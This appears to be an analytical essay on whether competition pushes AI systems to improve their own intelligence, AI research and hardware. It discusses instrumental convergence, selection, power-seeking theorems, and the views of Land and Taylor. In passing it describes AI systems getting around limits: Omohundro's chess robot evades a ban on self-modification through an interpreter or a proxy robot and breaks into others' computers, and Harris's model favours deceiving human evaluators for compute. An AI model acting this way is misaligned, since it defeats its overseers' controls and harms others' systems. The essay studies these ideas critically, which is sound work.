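# Competition as a pressure on AI systems to improve themselves, AI research and computer hardware

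## What the argument says, and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for things in limited supply, including computing power, money, users and permission to keep running. Some researchers in AI safety and evolutionary biology argue that this competition will push the systems to raise their own intelligence, advance AI research and build better computer hardware. In this debate, self-improvement means any way a system raises its own abilities, whether by changing its software, training a successor or obtaining better hardware. It is called recursive self-improvement when each improved version helps make the next. AI systems already help design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), describes their role as substantial and growing. The dispute is over whether competition would drive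 AI systems to improve themselves further even if nobody had planned it.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems vary, both in ability and in how much effort they put into improvement.
2. They compete for something scarce: compute (the computing power available to train or run AI systems), money, users, or permission to run.
3. Greater intelligence, better AI research and better hardware help a system to win the scarce thing.
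4. So systems that pursue these improvements come to prevail.

The first two ideas are easier to accept. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) say that variation comes from training and that the competition is for compute, capital and attention.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give it some support in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, where they expect agents that act on their own and adapt while in use to have an edge over systems that cannot adapt or that keep a human in the loop. But a system can also win users by flattering them, or win a contract by being cheap. Harris shows that selection in his model favours deception along with ability if deceiving human evaluators gets a system extra compute beyond what its real ability gets it. Intelligence may be one of several traits that help a system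 win, and if buyers care mainly about price, the market could favour smaller, less capable systems.

The conclusion is about improvers' share of the population. They could come to hold nearly all the compute even if abilities rose slowly or levelled off, so a claim of runaway growth in intelligence needs separate support.

### Two routes to the conclusion

One argument for the conclusion is based on the systems' own reasoning. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If a system has the final goal of moving freight cheaply, and a faster chip would let it find cheaper routes, obtaining the chip becomes an instrumental goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point into the claim, now called instrumental convergence, that systems with very different final goals would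 share many instrumental goals, including self-improvement.

The other way is through selection, a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants multiply or persist more than others. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it does so, or at which it gains resources. Fitness in this sense is not a measure of quality or intelligence, or a goal. *Instrumental succession*, an August 2026 paper on the transfer of agency to AI, calls reproduction the "primary terminal goal" of humans in an evolutionary sense, which is easy to confuse with a goal that people hold. What evolution favoured in people's ancestors is separate from what people themselves pursue; many use contraception, for example. The selection route depends only on what evolution favoured. As Lo and Zhao put it, the process need not involve any intention to reproduce.

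Either route can operate without the other. Suppose a firm runs a large population of freight-scheduling programs and copies each one weekly according to how much work it finished. One program in a hundred has a quirk, left over from training, of tidying up its own code, and these programs are copied at 1.1 times the rate of the rest. No program has a goal concerning its own speed, yet the tidying programs equal the others in number after about 48 weeks and make up more than 99 percent of the population after 100. Now suppose instead that there is only one scheduler, with no rivals and no copying, whose goal is cheap freight. It understands computers well enough to work out how a faster chip would help, so it designs one and improves its own hardware.

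The reasoning route does not strictly need competition, though a rival adds urgency, since a system that loses its servers to someone else can no longer pursue any goal. The selection route needs competition but not foresight. The two routes can favor opposite behavior. For example, a system might reason that it should leave itself unchanged, then lose ground to a less thoughtful system that changed itself.

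### The conditions for natural selection

The three premises are silent on one thing that the selection route requires, which is inheritance. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, compares the standard statements of what evolution by natural selection needs. The best-known list comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin and has three items:

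- variation: members of the population differ in some trait;
- inheritance: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals;
- differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

Nothing in the list refers to genes or living things. Godfrey-Smith also doesn't require variation to be random, so selection can act on changes that an engineer makes on purpose or that a program makes to its own successor. He grants that selection may explain less when the variation already tends to be useful. If every change is a well-designed improvement, most of the progress comes from design rather than selection.

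The inheritance condition requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than randomly chosen members of different generations. Biological organisms meet this condition easily, but it is less certain that AI systems do, because, as Harris observes, an advanced system may design descendants that have little in common with it after a single generation. If a system that invests heavily in its own improvement builds a successor that is no more likely to do the same than any other system on the market, its success does nothing to make such investment more common. Reused code and training data would tend to preserve some resemblance, but how much of a disposition to self-improve passes from one model to the next is an empirical question.

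Two of Godfrey-Smith's test cases bear on software. In the first, every individual splits into two, but type A does so every day and type B every two days. Both types have the same number of offspring per individual, yet the ratio of A to B grows 32-fold in ten days. A line of AI systems that produces successors faster has the same kind of advantage, even if each version has no more successors than its rivals. The second case is culling, in which weaker individuals die and none reproduce. Culling changes the make-up of the population, but Godfrey-Smith largely accepts the view that it is only part of evolution by natural selection. Similarly, a company that shuts down its worse models but builds nothing from the better ones keeps the best of its existing models without producing any improved ones.

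### What reproduces and what competes

"Reproduction" can mean several things for software. Someone can copy a file of weights, the numbers that fix a trained model's behaviour, and run the copy on another machine. Hammond and colleagues note that copying is so cheap that developers can spread the large cost of training one model over millions of instances. Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of an old one, a technique called distillation, which passes on much of the old model's behaviour without copying its weights. Finally, a system can design its own successor, and Harris bases his model on this kind of reproduction. In his model, each program proposes descendants with probabilities that nobody controls, humans decide which of the proposed programs to run, and a program's fitness is the amount of compute that humans allot to its descendants.

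*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes breeder settings, in which humans control reproduction and set the standard, from ecosystem settings, in which systems multiply without human choice and the environment determines which persist. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread, because a breeder can refuse to copy a system that would have multiplied without human control. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance for biology in the line between natural and artificial selection, and he is right as far as the logic of the three conditions goes. Real cases may also fall between the two settings. Rana and Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators have no measure of when a deployment has become evolvable enough to call for controls.

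There is a further ambiguity in premise 2, over what "they" are. Four candidates turn up in the literature, often without a label:

- a model, that is, one fixed set of weights, which competes when a customer chooses between two vendors;
- a running agent, one instance of a model at work, which competes for processor time or for a task;
- a lineage, a system together with all the later systems descended from it;
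- a company, which competes for customers and capital and will scrap its own models to win them.

Philosophers of biology faced a similar problem. David Hull's terms, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, separate the "replicator", whose structure passes into the copies, from the "interactor", which does well or badly in its environment, as an individual deer does. With AI, the weights are the natural candidate for the replicator, while the interactor may be an agent, a fleet of agents or the firm that sells them.

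The prediction depends on whether the unit is the model, its lineage or the company. A model that builds a better successor may be retired as a result, so improvement looks like a loss for the model. For the lineage it is reproduction, and for the company it is a new product. Treating each agent as the unit raises a different difficulty, because many agents can share the same weights. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If such agents share weights, ending one has almost no effect on the lineage, but a fault in the weights can affect them all at once. In Harris's model, the lineage is the unit that matters over the long run. Its fate depends on how well a program's descendants design successful descendants of their own, and the compute a program earns today can be a poor guide to that.

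### Three things to improve

Premise 3 covers a system's own mind, the field of AI research and computer hardware, and the case for each is different. When an agent rewrites its own code to run faster, the gain stays with that agent until somebody copies it. A discovery about how to train AI systems is harder to keep, because rivals read about it or hire the people who made it. The benefit rivals get, which economists call a spillover, doesn't help the discoverer pull ahead. Better chips need factories and suppliers, take years to arrive, and may be sold to every competitor that can afford them.

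Hardware and software also advance at different speeds. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin tried to forecast artificial life (Farmer and Belin 1991, in *Artificial Life*). Hardware had improved steadily, by a factor of about 1,000 every twenty years, so they could extrapolate from that record. They found software much harder to predict because it depended on conceptual breakthroughs. Showing that a competing system gains by tuning its own code therefore does not show that it gains by paying for basic research or a chip plant.

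### Where the ideas came from

The oldest of these ideas comes from Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press in June 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Butler proposed that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because people keep and multiply the useful ones. He thought machines would depend on people to reproduce until they had reproductive organs of their own, which people might well supply because it was in their own interest.

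The statistician I. J. Good's argument for self-improving machines doesn't rely on selection or competition. In 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity (reproduced at organism.earth). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 piece by Good. The argument shows at most that a sufficiently able machine could improve on its own design, and doesn't explain why it would.

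Farmer and Belin expected economic and political pressure to make artificial organisms ever more sophisticated. At first, humans would redesign the organisms for commercial reasons, much as car makers revise their blueprints. Once the organisms were intelligent enough, they would modify themselves. Farmer and Belin called this Lamarckian, after the discredited theory that a giraffe that stretches its neck has longer-necked young. In their version, the giraffe sees that a longer neck would be useful and engineers it into its offspring. They expected this kind of evolution to be extremely fast, and Lo and Zhao (2026) have since modeled that expectation mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, if learning is effective enough, populations whose members generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster than populations that rely on inherited learning, and those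 adapt faster than populations under natural selection alone.

### Four views

Current opinion falls roughly into four camps. Omohundro and Bostrom hold that a capable goal-directed system would recognise that improving itself is useful. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others hold that competition favours certain kinds of system, whatever goals the systems have. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, which humans currently do. Boudry and his opponents agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree with him about how near it is and how safe it would be for humans to breed AI systems in the meantime. A fourth camp doubts Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, because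 a rational system might choose not to improve itself if the improved version might not share its goals.

The camps disagree about who decides which systems run, and by what standard. They also disagree about whether greater intelligence determines who gets the scarce resource, whether those who pay for research or better chips keep enough of the benefit to gain on rivals, and whether a system can change itself without changing its final goals.

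## Why a goal-directed system might choose to improve itself and its hardware

A change a system makes to itself affects every later task, while most of its other actions affect only the current one. Omohundro based his case for self-improvement on this difference, and gave a short version of it in a ten-minute conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The argument applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Once the system is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware. If it finds a more efficient algorithm or a faster way to learn, it will have "better performance forever" and achieve its goal more fully. It therefore has a reason to improve itself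 even if nobody designed it to value intelligence.

Mistakes would last too. A change that accidentally altered the system's goals would turn all its later work against the original ones. Some critics think this danger would deter a rational system from improving itself. Omohundro concludes only that the system would be careful, studying itself in detail before changing anything and spelling out its goals so that later versions could serve them.

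In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls tendencies of this kind "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom says he thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for many people, but nobody would call it a drive. Omohundro accepts that a system's goals can override a drive. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he describes this as an economic cost, since the system gives up whatever the improvement would have brought it.

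Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot seeks better search algorithms, more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro has also described it studying computer science and compiler design, because more efficient algorithms lead to better chess. For the same reason, it learns how its hardware works so that it can design and build better physical versions of itself.

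Omohundro doubts that a designer could simply forbid a system to improve itself. If changing itself would help the robot win games, a block on changing its code is one more obstacle to winning. The robot could obey a rule against editing its own source code and still run an improved version in an interpreter, a program that executes other programs. It could also build a second robot to the new design, or hire somebody to do the work. These methods are ordinary, but the argument assumes that the system is capable enough to find them and has no goal that weighs against using them.

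In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro argues that any sufficiently powerful AI will want to improve itself, because doing so makes every future action more effective. This doesn't quite follow, because the value of the improvement depends on how many future actions there will be, how much better each one gets, and what the system has to give up in the meantime.

### From software to hardware

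The Stanford talk also extends the argument to machines. Omohundro imagines a design program that receives a precisely stated problem, the mix of cases likely to come up, and a list of permitted technologies. It returns a hardware design and the software to run on it. If the permitted technology is a roomful of Dell PCs, the program decides how many to connect and how much memory to put in each. The technology might also be chips and graphics processors or, in the extreme case, the placement of individual atoms.

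At every level, the system should divide each resource so that a little more of it would help equally wherever it went. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle. For example, if another unit of power would speed up the memory more than the processor, the design should move some power from the processor to the memory. The principle also applies to a program's use of storage and the time it spends learning. According to the abstract of Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the drive towards efficiency leads to better algorithms and data compression, as well as atomically precise structures and computing that wastes as little energy as possible.

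So a system's reasons to improve its code are also reasons to improve its chips, despite their longer lead times. For atomic-scale hardware, Omohundro was relying on designs by the engineer Eric Drexler for machines that would build things atom by atom. Drexler, who was at the talk, interrupted to tell him that he was "crediting the device with too much ability".

A system can also get better hardware by acquiring machines that already exist, which is quicker than designing new chips. The chess robot of 2013 does this by breaking into other people's computers, though a robot could rent them instead. A system that wants more compute therefore has reason to advance chip design only if the extra gain from a new design justifies the wait.

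### When an improvement pays for itself

In the 2013 essay, Omohundro observes that making an efficiency improvement uses resources only once but benefits the system for the rest of its life, so the sooner the system makes it, the better. The total benefit depends heavily on how long the system lasts.

Suppose a system produces 1 unit a day of whatever it values, for T days. It can stop work for d days to make an improvement that multiplies its daily output by g. If it carries on, it produces T units. If it stops to improve, it produces g(T − d). Stopping produces more when g(T − d) > T, which means T > gd/(g − 1).

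Suppose the system has two possible projects. Rewriting its software takes 20 days and makes it 1.5 times as productive. Developing new hardware takes 60 days and makes it twice as productive. The software project increases total output if the system has more than 60 days in total, and the hardware project does so if it has more than 120.

| Days available | Output with no improvement | With new software | With new hardware |
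|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| 180 | 180 | 240 | 240 |
| 365 | 365 | 517.5 | 610 |

If the system has 30 days left, it should get on with its work. If it has 100, it should rewrite its software and leave the hardware alone, even though the hardware offers the bigger improvement. The hardware project is the better choice only if the system has more than 180 days. Two systems with the same final goal and the same intelligence could make opposite choices because one expects to run for a month and the other for a year. Omohundro's remark that a chess machine might want to build a spaceship also depends on how much time the system has. He told the Singularity Summit that the resources are in space and that fetching them makes sense "especially if their time horizon is very long".

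The time horizon T depends on the system's goal and may be longer than the system's life. If the chess robot's goal covers only games that it plays itself, T ends when its owners scrap it. If the goal also covers games that its successors win, T could span many generations of robots, and the robot might choose to design the machine that replaces it. Such a goal gives the individual system a reason to do what is good for its lineage.

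A system may not know how long it will keep running. Suppose that each day its operators or a rival may shut it down permanently, with probability p. If it survives the d days of work needed for an improvement, its expected remaining life is the same as it was at the start, but it is now g times as productive. The improvement is therefore worthwhile if g(1 − p)^d is greater than 1. The software project is worthwhile when the daily risk is below about 2 percent, and the hardware project when it is below about 1.15 percent. At a daily risk of 1.5 percent, the system should rewrite its software but not pursue the hardware project.

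A rival can make some improvements less urgent. A system that might lose its servers next week has a strong reason to look for quick gains and a weak reason to start a long hardware project. It might still do well to invest if the improvement would itself lower the risk in time, for example by making the system harder to attack or more valuable to the people who run it.

A system could keep making small improvements indefinitely instead of working in fixed projects, so it would have to decide when to stop. Omohundro notes that a system could also think endlessly about how to think, but that at some point acting has a higher expected value than further thought. When to stop improving depends on how the gains build up. Suppose each day of improvement adds 2.5 percent of the system's original speed. With 100 days available, it should spend 30 of them improving, which would give a total output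 equal to 122.5 days of work at its original speed. With 365 days, it should spend about 162 improving. However long it had, it should never spend more than half its time on improvement.

Suppose instead that each day's work adds 2 percent to the system's current speed, because a better version also makes the next improvement faster. This is recursive self-improvement. The daily gain starts smaller but compounds, so the best plan is to keep improving until about 50 days from the end. A system with a year would spend about 315 days improving itself. We can't tell from a system's goals which of the two patterns real research would follow, but the pattern matters far more than whether the system is playing chess or moving freight.

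### Bostrom's version and its limits

Bostrom reaches many of the same conclusions as Omohundro but qualifies them more. He treats cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition as separate instrumental goals and gives conditions for each.

His discussion of cognitive enhancement starts from the idea that better reasoning tends to produce better decisions and so helps with most final goals. Better information helps in the same way. In formal decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by making its best decision with the information than by making its best decision without it. This value is never negative, because an ideal agent can ignore information it has no use for, but it is zero if the information wouldn't change any decision. Something similar holds for intelligence, since a freight scheduler that already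 finds the cheapest routes would gain nothing from getting better at finding them.

Intelligence also has costs, such as the time it takes to acquire and the storage and processing it needs. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which swims about as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may not even need consistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker could in theory take money from anyone whose probabilities don't add up, but an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, may lose little by leaving them as they are. (Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove such weaknesses before any rival finds them, if doing so isn't too expensive.)

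Bostrom adds that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. This exception is important for AI, because a modest system that can send its hard questions to a much stronger one for a small fee has little reason to spend months making itself as intelligent. It has more reason to improve itself if the stronger system is unreliable, belongs to a competitor or might be withdrawn.

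Bostrom describes one case in which enhancement is enormously valuable. An agent with fairly open-ended goals might be in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so gain a decisive advantage that lets it shape the future as it likes. Both g and T in the arithmetic above would then be huge. Because only one agent can be first, this reason to improve is strongest for a system at or near the front of the field. A system far behind can't count on gaining the same advantage, however much it improves.

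Bostrom defines better technology as more efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs that the agent values, such as algorithms that run faster on the same hardware or engineering that uses less material or energy. He weighs the benefits against the resources needed to get the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what the agent already has. He also warns that a more efficient technology is not necessarily better for everybody. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them. An AI system might likewise have reason to oppose a new chip that mainly suited its rivals.

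He is most confident about a superintelligent singleton, that is, a single decision-maker with no serious rival. Such an agent would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it to arrange the world as it wished. Even so, he lists several reasons why it might leave some technology undeveloped:

- it foresees no use for the technology;
- the cost is too high for the expected benefit, perhaps because the agent cares much more about the near future than the distant future;
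- one of its final goals rules out that line of development;
- the technology could threaten its internal stability, as weapons of mass destruction might threaten a world government;
- it has made a binding commitment not to develop it.

Bostrom notes that a singleton would also lose some present-day reasons for developing technology, such as the pressure of unwanted arms races. Rivalry can therefore create a reason to build technology that a singleton would not build.

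Resources come last on his list. More computing power would let a superintelligence run faster and for longer, and more matter and energy would let it build backups and defences. Even a goal that sounds easy to satisfy might not limit how many resources it acquires. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, check them, and then keep acquiring resources to check them again, as long as the extra checks didn't require it to sacrifice anything else it cared about. If each check required even a small sacrifice, the agent would eventually stop, because each new check is worth less than the one before.

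Impatience also doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acquiring more. Suppose an agent values everything in the distant future at a tiny fraction of its present worth. If it sends out one more space probe in 100 million years, that fraction applies both to the resources used for the trip and to what the probe brings back soon afterwards, so the trip is as worthwhile as ever. The hardware project in the example is different because the agent gives up 60 days of output before it gets anything in return. Impatience counts against an investment when the benefits come long after the resources are used, as they usually do with new chips.

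All this is less certain when other agents have similar power. Competitors may already hold everything worth having, in which case a latecomer gains little by preparing to expand. More generally, Bostrom writes that strategic considerations complicate the reasons for acquiring resources in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". His account is clearest for an agent that has no competitors or is about to leave them behind. It supports the claim that many systems would find improvement useful, but it is much less useful for predicting what a system would do among competitors, the situation an argument from competition is about.

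### What the theorems prove

Two groups of researchers have expressed parts of this reasoning mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent's use of resources in a universe divided into regions. The agent can act in each region, and some actions require resources while others produce them. The agent cares only about the final state of the regions, so it picks the feasible strategy that leads to the final state it values most.

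They are interested in regions to which the agent is indifferent, because an agent might be expected to leave those alone. Their central idea is the "cheap lunch", a series of actions that may need some resources along the way but returns them all and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually pay back the energy that went into them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things:

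- If a cheap lunch is available in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and doesn't interfere with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources there.
- If those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources there.
- The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in that region.

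In a toy example, each region is a row of bits. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, but this makes the bit useless. It can also use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in region A, which contains three 0s. The goal doesn't depend on what happens to region B, which contains three usable bits. The agent burns all three bits in B to get the energy it needs to fill A with 1s.

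The model applies fairly well to improvements in hardware but hardly at all to improvements in thinking. It counts machines and techniques as resources if they allow an agent to do things it otherwise couldn't, so the theorems would cover a chip factory that returned at least the resources used to build it and made better outcomes possible. But the agent in the model already picks the best of all feasible strategies, as if it knew everything relevant, so greater intelligence couldn't help it choose better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent intelligence enhancement "only crudely", for instance by letting an agent act once every hundred turns until it acquires a resource that lets it act more often. They suggest that an incentive to acquire computing power or become more rational may apply only to agents with limited powers of reasoning, which they leave to future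 work. The model also gives no weight to speed, since only the final state counts. The agent loses nothing by preparing for sixty days unless the delay rules out a better outcome.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take a different approach and study options. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much later rewards count. At 0 the agent looks only one step ahead, and at 1 it cares only about its average reward over the long run. They define the power of a state s as

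POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in the state itself, V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent can get from there if it acts optimally, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high power, then, if an agent there could do well at a wide range of goals.

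In a simple case, every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state that it can never leave gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states, and stay in either, takes the better one and gets 2/3 on average. With nine such states to choose from, it would get 9/10 on average.

Turner and colleagues prove that if the options open from one state include a relabelled copy of the options open from another, the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. Under somewhat stricter conditions, going to that state also tends to be optimal. "Most" means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. For example, if an agent can end up in any of a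 thousand states, including shutdown, and exactly one of them carries a reward, shutdown is the best state in only one case out of a thousand. For the same reason, agents that maximize their average reward in Pac-Man tend to avoid dying immediately, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's real score.

These theorems seem to support making an upgrade that opens up new options and closes off none, but there are two difficulties. First, the agent already follows an optimal policy, so, as in the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, it can gain only from being able to do more, not from better judgement. Second, the result about shutdown concerns agents for which γ is 1, and such agents ignore any temporary loss. They in effect have an unlimited horizon, on which both the software and hardware projects in the worked example would be worthwhile. The results for impatient agents require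 the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, including its timing, and a long wait before the new options open up will generally prevent this. Turner and colleagues give an example of an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that they don't prove this. Thorstad also separates the claim that something would be useful for many goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it, since an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice some of them for another. Counting shuffled reward functions doesn't predict how real systems will behave, because developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues accept that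 some of the shuffled versions may be much more likely in practice than others. Their theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments, while real systems learn policies that are rarely optimal. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

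## Why competition might favour self-improving systems whatever they want

The theorems about resources and options describe one agent with a goal and a plan, but selection can favour some systems over others without either. Several authors expect competition to select for systems that are good at improving themselves. They disagree about what kind of competition would do this, and few of them say much about computer hardware.

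### Rivals that profit from mistakes

Omohundro combines the two routes in his conference talk. He describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and never improve its position by its own standards. A taxi firm that noticed could charge it for every leg. At $10 a leg, the agent would pay the firm $30 per circuit and end up back in Memphis.

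Competitors therefore have an incentive to look for each other's irrationalities, and an agent that keeps losing money this way either corrects itself or runs out. Omohundro thinks biological evolution works similarly. If a species behaves irrationally, its competitors gain by exploiting this, and natural selection tends to remove that behaviour. Neither the agent nor the species needs to understand what it is doing wrong.

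Markets and evolution put pressure only on the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now. A self-improving system could also inspect its own structure for weaknesses that no rival has found yet, and remove them. Omohundro argues that this would bring it close to the rational agent of economic theory, which has consistent preferences and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability.

Consistency is a much weaker property than intelligence, though, since even a thermostat is consistent. The best link between the two is that perfect consistency in a complicated world takes more computation than any real system has. A system can at best avoid having weaknesses that its rivals are clever enough to find, and as its rivals get cleverer, it has to improve too. This gives it a reason to get better algorithms and more compute for its own decisions, but not to advance AI research in general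 or to design chips that it could buy.

### Intelligence pursued for its own sake

The philosopher Nick Land goes further, arguing in posts on the blog Outside in that a mind that uses its intelligence to increase its intelligence will beat one that uses it for any other goal. This is an attack on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) quotes the central passage of Land's post "Against Orthogonality". Land accepts Omohundro's list of instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and efficiency, but argues that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". In his view, nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones, and intelligence is the instrument that improves all the others.

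A second post, "Will-to-Think", presents this as a choice. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land's practical question is whether minds that accept such offers would beat minds that decline them, and he expects they would.

The argument seems to need four steps:

1. A system has a limited amount of effort to divide between raising its intelligence and everything else.
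2. Effort spent on intelligence makes later efforts to raise it more productive.
3. So a system that spends everything on intelligence draws further and further ahead of one that doesn't.
4. A system that is far enough ahead can take what its rivals need.

Step 2 holds only if gains in intelligence compound and there is no ceiling nearby. Suppose one system puts all its effort into its intelligence and grows by 2 percent a day, while another spends a tenth of its effort on moving freight and grows by 1.8 percent. The first is about twice as intelligent as the second after a year, and about 1,300 times as intelligent after ten years. If the daily gains are instead 2 and 1.8 percent of the original level, and so don't compound, the first system is less than 10 percent ahead after a year and can never be more than about 11 percent ahead. If there is a ceiling, both systems eventually reach the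 same level, even though the second spends some of its effort on freight.

Even if growth compounds, competition would eliminate only systems that turn from self-improvement to other goals too early. The freight scheduler, with a year to run and compounding gains of 2 percent a day, would put off all other work for about 315 days. Until then it would behave just like a system that cares only about intelligence, so competition couldn't favour one over the other. A defender of Land could reply that a mind loses something by carrying an unrelated goal through every change in how it understands the world. That may be true, but the disadvantage would have to be large enough to decide a contest.

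Step 4 has its own problem when systems compete in a market. A system that only improves itself has no customers, so someone else has to pay for its electricity. The freight scheduler gets its compute by scheduling freight. Land's argument applies much better to a system that already controls its own resources, or one whose owners are willing to fund it for years as a research project, than to a product on sale.

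Pollack finds it plausible that altruism, loyalty and honour began as aids to the survival of genes, but objects that Land can't know that there are no purposes outside nature. If there are none, Pollack adds, people are free to choose whatever goals they like. The evolutionary history can also count against Land. If it turned means of survival into things that people value for their own sake, then a long competitive process produced many different final goals and didn't remove them.

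Land's argument applies the most widely of these in principle, because a mind devoted to raising its intelligence would work on AI research and hardware whenever they were the best use of its effort. But Land doesn't explain how such a mind would stop its rivals from benefiting from its discoveries or chip factories, as step 3 requires.

Menezes (2016) argues that a system advanced enough to rewrite its own final goal will, in the absence of evolutionary pressure, simplify that goal until it has nothing left to do. For example, a chess robot that wanted a high number in its register of games won could just raise the number. If robots were competing for the same servers, those that did this would soon lose them to robots that had kept more demanding goals. Selection would then explain why any advanced system remained active at all. The argument assumes that systems would want to simplify their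 goals, which Omohundro denies for the usual case. A robot whose goal was to actually win games would achieve nothing by changing the register.

### Taylor's assessment

Land and the defenders of orthogonality disagree about whether goals change as intelligence grows. Jessica Taylor rejects both views in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). Taylor uses the strong form of the orthogonality thesis given by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which holds that pursuing a particular goal adds no difficulty to building an intelligent agent beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. Taylor formulates the opposite extreme on Land's behalf as a "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

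Taylor objects to full convergence because the standard theory of rational choice describes how an agent should combine its beliefs and preferences, but doesn't determine those preferences or the agent's starting beliefs about claims that nobody can test. Two perfectly rational agents could therefore go on wanting different things forever.

Another argument against strong orthogonality is that preferences become more consistent as intelligence grows. An unintelligent system can't have fully consistent preferences because working them out takes too much computation, and a very intelligent system with inconsistent preferences would be open to exploitation.

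Another argument is that learning can make a system's goal unclear. A system whose goal is paperclips needs a picture of what exists in the world and which parts of it are paperclips. As it learns more physics, it replaces that picture with one in which paperclips are no longer a natural category, so it must decide what its old goal now means. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate a goal from the old picture into the new one, and promises to change position if someone finds one.

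Taylor also uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting a growing number of programs bet on them. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and their probabilities can settle at almost any value, which counts against full convergence. But these probabilities shift as the algorithm runs longer and adjusts them to fit its other probabilities. Taylor sees no clean way to divide such a system into a part that changes with further computation and a part that stays fixed, as strong orthogonality seems to require.

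In this middle position, more intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from full convergence, "almost diagonal", but admits to not knowing what this number measures, so I would not rely on it.

Most of Taylor's arguments are about how thinking changes a mind, and only a few involve competition. One of these concerns competition inside a single system. A system that searches through an enormous number of programs may find one that is a better agent than itself, and that program may then take over. Taylor treats this as evidence that a designer's neat separation of beliefs from goals tends to fail as compute increases. The argument lends some support to Land's view that a fixed goal is hard to maintain, but it doesn't support the claim that the winner must be a system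 devoted to its own intelligence. Taylor's thesis also doesn't give any system a reason to advance AI research or build hardware.

### What competition wears away

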